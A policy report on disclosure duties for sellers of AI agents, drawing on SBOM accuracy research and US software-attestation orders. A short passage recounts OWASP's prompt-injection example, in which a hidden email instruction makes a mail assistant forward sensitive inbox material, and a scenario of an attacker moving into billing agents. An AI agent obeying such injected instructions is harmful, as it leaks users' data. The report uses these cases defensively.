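# Disclosure of Autonomous Capabilities to Buyers of AI Systems

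## What a buyer of an AI agent needs to know and cannot see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human input. Companies and public bodies buy agents to answer customers, handle purchasing and update records. An agent may use the buyer's own accounts to take an action that no employee asked for, a risk that ordinary software seldom carries. To judge whether that risk is acceptable, the buyer needs to know which actions the agent can take, what triggers it and when it must wait for a person. A sales demonstration may not show any of this. An agent disclosure is a structured record in which the seller gives the buyer these facts. The policy question is whether requiring sellers to provide one would better protect buyers.

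### What makes a product an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA instead describes what agents usually have in common, which is that they plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

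Most agents now on sale run on a large language model, a program that can only produce text in response to text. The agent's maker gives the model a goal and a list of tools, which are pieces of software that search a database, send a message or make a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model makes no further requests. Six cyber-security agencies from five countries name one more part that matters to a buyer in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). This is the trigger, a condition that causes the agent to act, such as a person's request or the arrival of an email.

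### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do if someone allows it and asks it to. Authority is what a particular installation allows the system to do, through the accounts, permissions and spending limits it has there. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person involved.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security foundation's catalogue of weaknesses, gives an example that shows the difference between capability, authority and autonomy. A user gives an assistant access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. The plugin that the developer chose for reading mail can also send it (capability), the assistant's login permits sending (authority), and no one has to approve a message before it goes out (autonomy). An attacker then sends the mailbox an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches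 the inbox for sensitive material and forwards what it finds. Any one of three changes would have prevented the leak: a plugin that can only read, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user reviews and sends every message by hand.

The seller decides what a plugin can do, and the buyer usually decides what the agent's login permits. An approval rule needs both, because the seller has to build the setting and the buyer has to switch it on. IMDA treats capability and authority as near-synonyms under the term "action-space", the range of actions an agent may take through its tools and connections. Buyers are better off separating the two, because a capability the agent can't use today becomes usable when someone widens its account permissions. The action-space can be very large. IMDA gives the example of agents whose main tool is a computer with a browser, which can do whatever a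 person could do at the same desk.

### The helpdesk assistant

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An online retailer buys a helpdesk assistant to draft replies to customers. An employee opens a complaint, clicks a button to get a draft, corrects it and sends it. The retailer connects the assistant to its customer database and billing system so that drafts can quote order numbers and payment dates. The account the IT department creates for this can change records as well as read them, because that is the default and nobody restricts it. For some months this has no effect, because the assistant has no function for changing records.

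Then the seller ships an update. The assistant now starts work whenever an email arrives. It reads the message, looks up the order, judges whether the customer is due a refund, issues it if so, and amends the customer's record. Staff can read a log afterwards. The product has a setting that would hold refunds for approval, but it is off.

The update changed the assistant's capability and autonomy, but not its authority. The assistant had held unused permission to pay out money through the billing system since installation, although nobody at the retailer had decided that software should do so.

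The hypothetical example is simpler than most real cases, but buyers have reported similar problems. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, who repeatedly described vendors introducing AI under existing contracts. Some vendors refused to let a city opt out of the new features, and several employees struggled to disable features embedded in software that the city could not do without. The interviews ended in June 2024, before most of today's agents reached the market, so they are evidence of how new functions arrive, not of what agents then do with them. The six agencies offer their own hypothetical scenario of what can happen once an agent is in use. A customer-support agent that received broad access at start-up triages tickets. An attacker compromises a scheduling component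 that the organisation added without properly reviewing its privileges, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

An agent can also change without an update. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)* that an agent that learns while in use may be able to do very different things a year into the contract.

### Five levels of autonomy

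The autonomy scale used here comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | The helpdesk assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Drafts a reply when an employee clicks |
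| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any point | Looks up the order while the employee writes the reply, or the reverse |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's preferences and expertise | Handles the complaint, but asks how generous to be about late deliveries |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or before consequential actions | Prepares the refund and waits for a yes |
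| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read logs and switch it off | Pays the refund, amends the record and logs both |

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so separately from its capability. To show this, they describe one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. The helpdesk assistant was at L1 when first sold. After the update it runs at L5, or at L4 in an office where someone has found and turned on the approval setting. The difference between L4 and L5 can be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever appears in front of them, and a clerk with a long queue of refunds is likely to do that.

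An autonomy level therefore applies only to a product in a particular configuration. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that business agents operate at L1 or L2 while a person sets them up step by step, but often run at L3 to L5 once deployed. The level also doesn't measure danger. An agent that asks before each step may have access to a payroll system, while one that runs all day without supervision may be harmless because it can use only a calculator. A buyer needs to know both the level and the action space, meaning the set of actions the agent can take, and needs updated information on both after every change. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify an agent's maximum level, but accept that adding a single tool, such as one that can alter a database, could invalidate the certificate.

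Other scales are in use, so a level number can mislead if the scale isn't named. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels unchanged. IMDA draws on the same work but describes four degrees of human involvement, none of them called "consultant". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which the AI, not the user, is the "consultant" at level 2. It also includes a scale that reserves "full autonomy" for a system able to perform all tasks without oversight, which no product on the market can do. The updated helpdesk assistant would still be at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which depends only on whether a person has a part in the assistant's work.

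### A chain in which nobody sees the whole

An installed agent usually involves three parties. The model developer trains the language model, the seller builds a product on it by writing the instructions and attaching the tools, and the buyer connects the product to its own systems. One company may fill the first two roles, but often the seller rents the model from someone else.

The model developer, the seller and the buyer each know only part of what there is to know about an AI agent. The developer has tested the model and may publish the results in a system card, a report on a system's tests, limits and safeguards, but does not know that a particular retailer has connected the model to a billing system. The seller knows the agent's tools and instructions but cannot inspect how the model came to behave as it does, and may not know what permissions each customer has granted. The buyer can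 look up those permissions but cannot see the rest. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business user, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed. Records of what an agent did can also be split among several providers, and the law firm Bristows advises customers to agree by contract how they will piece the logs together.

So no single party can write a complete disclosure. The seller cannot state what authority the assistant has at the retailer, because the retailer sets it. The seller can state what the assistant will do under a given condition. For example, if this version has an account that can write to the billing system, it will issue refunds without approval when an email arrives, unless the buyer changes a named setting. If the seller provides that statement, the retailer can check the condition against its own accounts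 in a few minutes.

Even sound advice is hard to follow when a buyer doesn't know what an agent can do. The six agencies tell organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that believed it had bought a drafting tool would have thought it was following this advice. Buyers also cannot rely on sellers to volunteer the missing information. Johnson and colleagues collected several accounts of vendors that gave basic information about an AI system only when asked, and employees in the less prepared cities did not know what to ask.

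### Ingredients, practices and abilities

Software sellers have given buyers different kinds of information under earlier disclosure schemes. A disclosure of ingredients lists what is in the product. The main example is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. A disclosure of practices describes how the seller built the product and runs its business. Attestations, in which a seller signs a statement that it meets certain requirements, are of this kind. Vendor questionnaires, which buyers send out before a purchase, also mostly cover practices. A disclosure of abilities describes what the product can do.

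After the helpdesk update, the product's list of components might gain one line, for a payments library, or none if the library was already there. An alert engineer could infer from that line that the product had something to do with payments, but not that a stranger's email could trigger a payment. The seller's statement that it reviews its code and encrypts its data would remain true, and only a disclosure of abilities would have to change.

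Experience with the older schemes therefore carries over to agents unevenly. Evidence about whether documents reach the right people and get read probably still applies, because it concerns organisations' habits more than the documents' content. Evidence about accuracy carries over less well, because software can scan a program and list its components but cannot list everything a language model will do with a billing login. The six agencies note that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated, so even an honest seller may not know everything an agent will do.

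### The steps between a duty and a safer product

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) offers a way to judge such schemes. It examines eight US transparency policies, from company accounts to nutrition labels, and describes an "action cycle" in which a discloser publishes information, users change what they do in response, and the discloser notices and responds in turn. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades completed the cycle. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a letter from A to C in the window after each hygiene inspection. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

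That cycle starts from information that is already accurate and available, which for AI agents is too much to assume. With the earlier links added, a disclosure has to pass six steps before it improves the product:

1. **A duty exists and covers the product.** Exemptions can hollow it out. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, cite US nutrition labelling, which at that time left out fast-food restaurants.
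2. **The record is accurate.** The same brief reports that nobody knew how reliable companies' figures on toxic pollution were, because no one audited them systematically.
3. **It reaches the buyer.** In some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could obtain cheap or free AI tools without telling the IT department, so a record sent to that department would have missed them. For the helpdesk assistant the record also has to arrive a second time, with the update.
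4. **The buyer reads it and understands it.** One privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for performance figures and then could not tell whether the figures were good.
5. **The buyer acts.** Some city reviewers had no power over the final decision, and purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed the city's standards.
6. **The seller changes the product.** This requires that the seller notice why customers are leaving or complaining, and that it be able to do something about it.

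Later sections test each scheme against these six steps. A scheme can do well on several of them and still achieve nothing, because it fails if any one step fails. If each step held four times in five, independently of the others, all six would hold about one time in four.

The buyer of an agent can reduce its own risk more directly than a diner can. A diner who sees a C can only eat elsewhere, and the kitchen stays dirty until enough people do. A retailer that learns what the update does can withdraw the assistant's write access or switch on the approval setting the same afternoon, and is safer even if the seller changes nothing. Much of the benefit for agents can therefore come at the fifth step, which makes the third and fourth more important than they might seem, because the retailer has to receive the facts in a usable form before the first refund goes out.

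## Software bills of materials: what they record and how accurate they are

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product, many of which are libraries, ready-made code that other people wrote and often give away. When someone finds a flaw in a library, every product that contains it may be open to attack. Buyers usually cannot tell from the outside which products contain the library, but an SBOM should let them look it up. In July 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published minimum contents for SBOMs, under an executive order that brought SBOMs into federal purchasing.

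### How an SBOM works: the Log4j example

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. In December 2021, news broke of a flaw in it that let an attacker take over a server by getting the server to log a specially written line of text. Many commercial products contained Log4j, and organisations had to find out whether the ones they used did. Suppose the retailer from the helpdesk example was using an outside seller's order-tracking program at the time.

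Before releasing that program, the seller would have run a generator, a tool that reads the files listing the program's libraries. Some of these are project files, which name the libraries the developers chose, often with a range of acceptable versions. Others are lock files. A package manager, which downloads the libraries, writes a lock file to record the exact version of everything it installed, including libraries that other libraries need. Log4j was often one of these indirect dependencies, so the developers of the tracking program might have picked a search library without noticing that it used Log4j.

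The generator writes its results in one of two common formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. The entry for Log4j would give the component's name and version (log4j-core, 2.14.1), its supplier, an identifier for looking it up in databases, and the component that depends on it. The seller then has to get the SBOM to the retailer, by including it with the installation, posting it at an address tied to that version, or letting customers' systems fetch it automatically.

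A retailer that buys a program can load its software bill of materials (SBOM) into a scanner, which compares each component's name and version with a database of known flaws. If the SBOM lists Log4j 2.14.1, the scanner raises an alert because the database entry for the Log4j flaw covers that version. The retailer can disconnect the program that day without waiting to hear from the seller.

The alert shows that the flawed library is present, but not that an attacker can reach the flawed part, because the tracking program may never use it. The seller can address this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) notice, which gives the status of a particular flaw in a particular product, for example "not affected". *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) repeats the usual advice to keep the VEX notice in a separate document linked to the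 SBOM. This makes sense because the components of a given version stay the same while knowledge of their flaws grows. But a VEX notice only records the seller's judgement, as Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) point out in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, and nothing in the format checks that judgement.

Advocates of SBOMs often cite the Log4j vulnerability. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) states that organisations with an SBOM could quickly find out whether they were exposed, but gives no figures on how many did. NTIA had published its minimum elements for an SBOM only five months before the vulnerability became public, so probably few buyers had SBOMs to consult.

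### The minimum contents of 2021 and 2026

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner agencies in the US and abroad, replaced the NTIA document on 29 July 2026. It keeps the seven original data fields, some under new names, and adds ten.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields for each component | Supplier, name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship | The same five (the supplier is now the "producer"), plus licence, hash value and hash algorithm |
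| Fields for the SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | The same two, plus the author's signature, format name and version, tool name and version, the SBOM's own version, and the stage of development at which the author generated it |
| Coverage | Top-level dependencies | All components, including indirect dependencies |
| Missing information | "Known unknowns" | The author states whether an item is unknown or withheld |
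| Errors | Recipients make allowance for mistakes | Authors correct errors promptly, and buyers may weigh errors in their decisions |

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. If the hash of a buyer's copy matches the one in the SBOM, the buyer knows that the SBOM describes that copy. The document is guidance and creates no new legal requirements.

The change in coverage matters most for a flaw like Log4j. Under the 2021 minimum, the seller of the tracking program could list the search library, leave out the Log4j inside it, and still comply. CISA now wants the list to be complete enough that a buyer can conclude that a flaw does not affect the product if the flawed component is not listed. That conclusion is sound only if the whole list is complete, whereas a single entry is enough to show that a component is present. A buyer of an AI agent would likewise want to conclude that the helpdesk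 assistant can't pay refunds if its disclosure doesn't mention them.

SBOM authors cannot always fill in every field, and the 2021 document left it unclear what a gap meant. The 2026 text says that the author should state "whether the information is unknown to the SBOM author" or whether the author is withholding it. Authors should also have a process for answering questions about security-related information they have removed, and a buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data about components. With this information, a buyer can investigate components that the seller cannot identify and negotiate over those it refuses to name. The rule relies on honesty, however, because a seller that writes "unknown" when it is withholding information is unlikely to be caught.

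The digital signature in the new field proves who wrote the SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but a false list can still carry a valid signature. CISA acknowledges that buyers may also want to confirm that an SBOM is accurate and complete, but puts this outside the document's scope. It suggests that buyers look for unlisted components themselves, for example with tools that analyse the finished program, though buyers with the staff to do that need the SBOM less than others do.

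Cloud software, which the seller or another provider runs on remote servers, fits the scheme badly for a different reason. The 2026 document calls for a new SBOM with every version or update. Because cloud software can change so often, CISA warns that the SBOMs may overwhelm both the companies that send them and those that receive them. Customers' systems could instead fetch a snapshot when they need one. Buyers also have fewer options with cloud software, because usually only the provider can install a repair. The helpdesk assistant is probably cloud software, and a new SBOM every few days could make an important update easy to miss.

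The document applies to AI systems as it does to other software. It adds no AI-specific fields, leaving those to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

### How accurate the lists are

GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, can generate an SBOM automatically for the projects it hosts. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, collected these SBOMs for 10,000 popular and actively maintained projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, and checked them against the 2021 minimum. None passed, because GitHub never fills in the supplier's name. The only other field with gaps was the version number of top-level dependencies. If GitHub had added the suppliers, about 30% of the Python projects and 99% of the Swift projects would have passed, with the other languages in between.

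A field can be filled in and still contain errors. Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four generators on 200 projects in each of three languages. They used each language's own package tools to work out the true list of components, then compared it with each generator's output. In the table, "found" is the share of the true components that the generator listed, and "correct" is the share of listed components that were actually in the project.

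| Generator | Python: found / correct | Java: found / correct | JavaScript: found / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57% / 34% | 38% / 47% | 87% / 88% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66% / 44% | 98% / 79% | 80% / 88% |
| Trivy | 32% / 20% | 55% / 56% | 27% / 65% |
| Syft | 34% / 13% | 37% / 56% | 40% / 64% |

Only the Java column is relevant to Log4j. A buyer would very probably have found the library in an SBOM from Microsoft's generator, but could easily have missed it with one from GitHub's. GitHub's generator omits a library's dependencies when the developer has not specified the library's version, and Log4j was often a dependency of another library.

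Missing version numbers also make matching less precise. When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up one exact version of setuptools, a Python library, the database returned two known flaws. Without the version number it returned six, and a buyer could not have told which applied. The omission often starts with the developers rather than the generator. In 62% of the 9,575 cases of missing Python versions that the researchers examined, the developers had listed the library without specifying a version.

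Different generators also produce very different lists for the same program. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six generators on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and repeated the test a year later with updated versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total. Every generator filled in the fields that its format makes compulsory, but most of those fields describe the SBOM and not the software. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of generators as the number of components both listed, divided by the length of the longer list. The average overlap was 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python in 2024, and 7%, 9% and 8% in 2025. Updating a generator also changed its results, and its new list for a project matched only about half of its own list from the year before.

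These averages make the field look somewhat worse than it is because they include generators that barely work for this purpose. One of the six, scancode, found none of the components in a test on 100 Python projects, and for half of the projects it listed only itself. The best pair of generators agreed on 64% of Java components. But a buyer may not know which generator a seller used or how good it is, which is one reason the 2026 minimum includes the tool's name.

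The results are hard to reconcile with CISA's reason for removing the old allowance for mistakes. CISA says tools have improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Wang and colleagues finished their second round nine months before CISA's document came out and found no significant improvement in agreement between generators.

Zhou and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They gave Syft and Trivy only lock files, from projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP, and the two generators produced identical lists that matched the lock files perfectly. Because the researchers also used the lock files to judge accuracy, this result shows only that a generator can copy a good record faithfully. It also suggests that many errors arise when a generator has to infer components from a less precise record. In one well-known Python project, both generators detected only five of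 the 15 libraries named in the project file. After the researchers created a lock file, both listed the same 32 components. Only 741 of the 2,414 projects in the study already had a lock file. The researchers' scripts could create one for 96% of the remaining Rust projects but for only 19% of the remaining Python projects.

Even a perfect lock file misses software that enters a product by another route. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes how developers may copy files in by hand, install programs with scripts, or repackage libraries under new names. Repackaging removes the label that a scanner looks for, so a vulnerable copy of Log4j can go unnoticed. The paper also identifies 57 add-ons for Jenkins, a tool for building software, that contained a different version of a library from the one declared. In such cases, an SBOM can list a safe version while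 the product runs a vulnerable one. An earlier study cited in the paper examined more than 3,500 ready-to-run software images and found that 51% contained manually installed software, of which leading SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70%. According to the paper, when a serious flaw in React, a library for building web pages, became public in December 2025, four years after the Log4j flaw, the industry still had no established automatic way to be sure whether a product contained a particular library.

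Nearly all of these measurements come from open-source projects and public downloads, because researchers can inspect them. A commercial seller knows how it built its product, so it could list the components more accurately than an outsider with a scanner. It could also leave components out on purpose. The studies therefore show what the tools can do but provide little evidence about the quality of the SBOMs that paying customers receive.

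For AI agents, the findings apply most directly to facts that software can read, such as which tools an agent has and what its account permits. They suggest that a disclosure rule should name the record from which the seller must take the list. For tools, that could be the configuration the running agent loads, which is comparable to a lock file, rather than the product's documentation. No such record exists for the model's behaviour, so that part of the disclosure will probably be less accurate than an SBOM.

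### False alarms and missing follow-up notices

Scanning an accurate SBOM still produces many alerts that don't matter. Zhou and colleagues generated SBOMs from the lock files of 16 projects, four in each of four languages, and ran two scanners on them. The scanners reported 113 flaws. The researchers then read the source code to check whether each flaw affected the project's use of the library, and confirmed nine. The other 104, or 92%, were false alarms. One Ruby project used a small part of a large library, and the scanners reported ten flaws in that library, nearly all related to web attacks, although the project never loaded the parts concerned.

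Sixteen projects are too few to establish the rate for software in general, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a way to exploit some flaw. But the underlying problem affects any scanner that checks only names and versions, because it cannot detect how a program uses a component. When Zhou and colleagues checked whether each project ever called the flawed function, the list shrank from 113 alerts to 42 and still included all nine real flaws. They automated the check for 12 projects written in Go, whose flaw database records which functions are affected, and cut the alerts from 121 to 31. Databases for most other languages describe the affected functions only in prose, if at all. Buyers of commercial software also seldom have the source code that the check requires.

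The buyer therefore depends on the seller's VEX notice, and few sellers appear to write them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a day of discussion in July 2025 with 12 people from six US government agencies. The participants said that the use of VEX remained low and that companies produced the notices only when told to. They thought sellers had a reason to hold back, because sharing information about flaws can expose a company to legal claims. They also said that VEX began with a large supplier that wanted to cut its customer-support costs and had flaws it did not intend to fix. That origin gives a buyer some reason to be wary of a notice that says "not affected".

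A VEX notice is the part of the SBOM system most like a disclosure of abilities. It describes what a product does with a component, just as an agent disclosure would describe what the helpdesk assistant does with its access to the billing system. If sellers of ordinary software avoid such statements for fear of liability, sellers of agents will probably hesitate too, especially because their products' behaviour is harder to predict.

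### Who has SBOMs and what they do with them

Early surveys of practitioners found more interest in SBOMs than use. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were either implementing an SBOM strategy or still planning one. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite the foundation's survey of 412 organisations, many of which were unfamiliar with SBOMs or unsure how to produce and use them. They also summarise interviews and a survey by Xia and colleagues, who found limited adoption and no agreement on what an SBOM should contain, even among projects that generated them. Practitioners in that research wanted better tools for using SBOMs and a way to verify them. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), reports that most of the studies it covers describe SBOMs as not widely used.

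Counts of published SBOMs are also low. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 mostly popular open-source projects for SBOMs made for security or legal compliance, excluding test files and research material, and found them in 152 projects, about 0.6%. The 620 files averaged 7.1 out of 10 for quality, but the score measures whether an SBOM is complete and well formed, not whether it is accurate. The low count is weak evidence about commercial sellers, because volunteers who give software away have no customers demanding an SBOM, and GitHub will generate one for anyone who asks. Earlier research cited in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* found that only 46% of projects with a generator installed published the result.

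Hamer and colleagues spoke to only 12 officials, all from agencies with an interest in software security, but the interviews give the most direct account of what happens when a buyer asks a seller for an SBOM. Some sellers said they could not provide one. Others sent a partial list, or said that the product contained open-source software without naming any. Sellers argued that agencies could not force them to hand over a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. One participant found that their agency's size gave it leverage, but smaller agencies lack that leverage, and a retailer buying a helpdesk assistant is in a weaker position than any of the agencies. For some products, there is also no other seller to turn to.

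Participants said that the SBOMs their agencies received meant little until combined with other sources, and one called the quality of the data and tools frustrating. Another participant trusted only SBOMs generated from the source code, so they asked sellers for the code and did this themselves. Most buyers cannot do this. Matching the components in an SBOM to known flaws also depends on the flaw databases, and participants complained that the organisations responsible for registering flaws could take several months to do so. Until a flaw is registered, a scanner cannot find it, however good the SBOM is. Participants wanted SBOMs that update continuously and reach the buyer's systems automatically, but regarded this as a dream.

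Some participants reported benefits. One said that an SBOM showed which components needed changing, so there was no need to analyse the whole program each time a new version arrived. This saves the buyer work at the fifth of the six steps from duty to safer product, where the buyer acts on what it has learned. A second participant predicted that companies would update old or vulnerable components to avoid the embarrassment of listing them. That would complete the sixth step, in which the seller improves the product, but the participants gave no example of it happening.

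It is still unclear whether SBOMs speed up repairs. CISA states that having them significantly improves an organisation's response time, but presents no data. The studies described here measure whether SBOMs exist, what they contain and how well scanners can use them, but none compares how quickly buyers with and without SBOMs repaired the same flaw.

A simple comparison would not settle the matter either, because organisations that collect SBOMs probably also have larger security teams and better records of what they run, and would have dealt with Log4j faster anyway. A convincing study would compare similar buyers with and without SBOMs, where the difference was unrelated to their competence, for example because a requirement reached some of them earlier. It would measure the time from the announcement of a flaw until each buyer disconnected or repaired the product.

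## US executive orders on software supply chains: from mandate to withdrawal

Between 2021 and 2026, the US government tried to use its buying power to make software sellers disclose how they develop their products. Federal agencies were to use a product only if the seller had signed an attestation that it followed certain secure practices. The first forms were due in June 2024. The White House dropped the government-wide requirement in January 2026.

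The policy began as a response to an attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion program many agencies used to monitor their networks. *Cybersecurity*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, recounts that an attacker hid code in a file that later went out with Orion updates. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. A list of components would probably not have revealed the problem, because the attacker had tampered with the seller's own product. That helps explain why the government asked mainly about sellers' practices and only secondarily about components.

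Six documents show how the policy changed. Two bodies appear throughout: the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives agencies their operating instructions, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

| Document | Who had to state what, and to whom | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028, May 2021 | Sellers owed nothing yet; NIST was to write guidance and OMB was to make agencies follow it | Nobody yet |
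| OMB memorandum M-22-18, September 2022 | Sellers attested to each agency using their software that they followed listed practices | The agency, which could ask for an outside assessment |
| OMB memorandum M-23-16, June 2023 | The same, with later deadlines and more exemptions | The agency; OMB ruled on extensions |
| Executive Order 14144, January 2025 | Sellers would send attestations, supporting evidence and a list of civilian agency customers to CISA, the federal cyber-security agency | CISA, for the completeness of every form and the truth of a sample |
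| Executive Order 14306, June 2025 | The January plan disappeared; the duty under the two memoranda remained | The agency |
| OMB memorandum M-26-05, January 2026 | Sellers state whatever an individual agency decides to ask for | The agency |

### How purchasing power was meant to work

President Biden's order of May 2021 (Federal Register, 2021) gave instructions to government bodies and placed no direct duty on sellers. NIST was to publish guidance on secure development, and within 30 days OMB was to start making agencies follow it for newly bought software. The Department of Homeland Security was to propose contract language requiring suppliers to comply and to attest that they did. The council that writes the government's purchasing rules would review that language and amend the rules. Agencies would then remove noncompliant products from their contracts, and the threat of removal would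 have made sellers comply.

The council had not yet published even a proposed rule on contract language when CISA opened a website for submitting the forms in 2024. *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*, a legal briefing from that year, explained that such a rule was needed to make an internal requirement on agencies part of the purchasing process. Until then, an agency that used software without a form violated OMB's instructions, but the seller was in breach only if its own contract mentioned the form. Departments had to write their own procedures. The Department of Commerce signed its *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) eight days before the first forms were due.

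GAO found in March 2024 that the responsible bodies had fully carried out 16 of the 17 leadership tasks in the order's software section. Most of those tasks were to issue guidance, definitions or instructions, so the count measures what the government issued, not what sellers did. The unfinished task was a list of the types of software that counted as "critical", the category with the earliest deadline. CISA had missed its own target of September 2023. Its officials doubted the data behind the list and worried about how agencies and companies would interpret it. Agencies had a definition of critical software, but each had to decide which products met it. A duty to disclose facts about AI agents would run into this problem sooner, because there is no agreed definition of an agent.

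### SBOMs remained optional

OMB's instructions under the 2021 order let agencies choose whether to require an SBOM from companies selling them software, though many accounts state that the order obliged every such company to supply one. The mistake is easy to make because the order required NIST's guidance to cover "providing a purchaser a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for each product". But that guidance affected sellers only through OMB's instructions to agencies. In memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young 2022), OMB's then director wrote that an SBOM "may be required by the agency", depending on how critical the software was. The follow-up memorandum, M-23-16, did not change this.

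The sellers who told federal officials in 2025 that no government-wide rule required them to provide a full SBOM were right, although any agency could have required one as a condition of purchase. Because the federal government never required SBOMs across all agencies, their patchy supply is poor evidence that compulsory disclosure fails.

### What sellers had to sign

The attestation was the compulsory part. Under M-22-18, a seller had to give its name, describe the products covered and confirm that it followed the practices listed on a standard form. CISA drew these practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and they included using automated tools to look for security flaws. Young told agencies to encourage sellers to cover a whole company or product line with one form, so that every agency could accept the same document.

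JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers* reports that CISA estimated the 2023 draft form would take about 3.3 hours to complete. The chief executive or a delegate had to sign, and the draft warned that a false statement could be a crime. The final form, released in March 2024, clarified that the signature covered code the seller had developed itself, according to Mondaq's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*. The government relied on the seller's own statement unless the seller submitted an assessment by an accredited outside body instead, which an agency could require for critical software.

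OMB first gave agencies until 11 June 2023 to collect forms for critical software. Two days before that date, with the form still not final, it issued M-23-16, which tied the deadlines to the form's approval. The deadlines became 8 June 2024 for critical software and three months later for other software.

The second memorandum, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023), also narrowed the duty to attest. It exempted proprietary software that anyone can obtain free of charge, such as web browsers, because users of such products "have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer". Young thereby acknowledged that purchasing power doesn't reach products nobody pays for, however widely agencies use them. The maker of a finished product had to attest, but the makers of its components did not, because the maker of the finished product was considered best placed to ensure its security. Under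 that rule, the seller of the helpdesk assistant would have signed a form, but a separate company that trained the model inside it probably would not have.

A seller that could not confirm every practice could instead name the practices it did not follow, explain what it did to limit the risk, and submit a plan to fix the gaps. M-23-16 added that the agency must ask OMB for an extension, and must stop using the software if the documents were missing or unsatisfactory. Stopping use was the strongest sanction in the scheme, but it was awkward to apply because the agency would have to give up a product it was already running.

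### What happened at one agency

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) is a federal agency that insures the private pensions of about 31 million Americans. *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025), a report by its Office of Inspector General, examines how the agency handled the forms for critical software. The report is based on fieldwork from November 2024 to April 2025 and gives a rare detailed view of the scheme in operation.

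PBGC listed 75 critical products. Months after the deadline, officials said they still lacked attestations for 22. The auditors found 26 forms on file, nine of which had arrived late. Although staff had already reviewed the forms for completeness, 16 did not meet the form's instructions, and nine of the 26 had a faulty attestation statement.

The auditors concluded that PBGC did not know how many of the 75 products had a form. One official told them that "the numbers don't always make sense". The inventory did not reliably record product names or the companies that made them, so staff could not match it to the forms.

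Two sellers admitted they did not follow every listed practice. One sent a plan but did not explain how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and the other sent neither a plan nor an explanation. M-23-16 required PBGC to stop using software in such cases, but PBGC kept both products. It also intended to accept the risk of the products with no attestation, and was waiting for OMB to explain how extensions and waivers would work. Officials blamed some gaps on slow or incomplete replies from sellers, and said an agency of PBGC's size lacked the leverage to make sellers comply.

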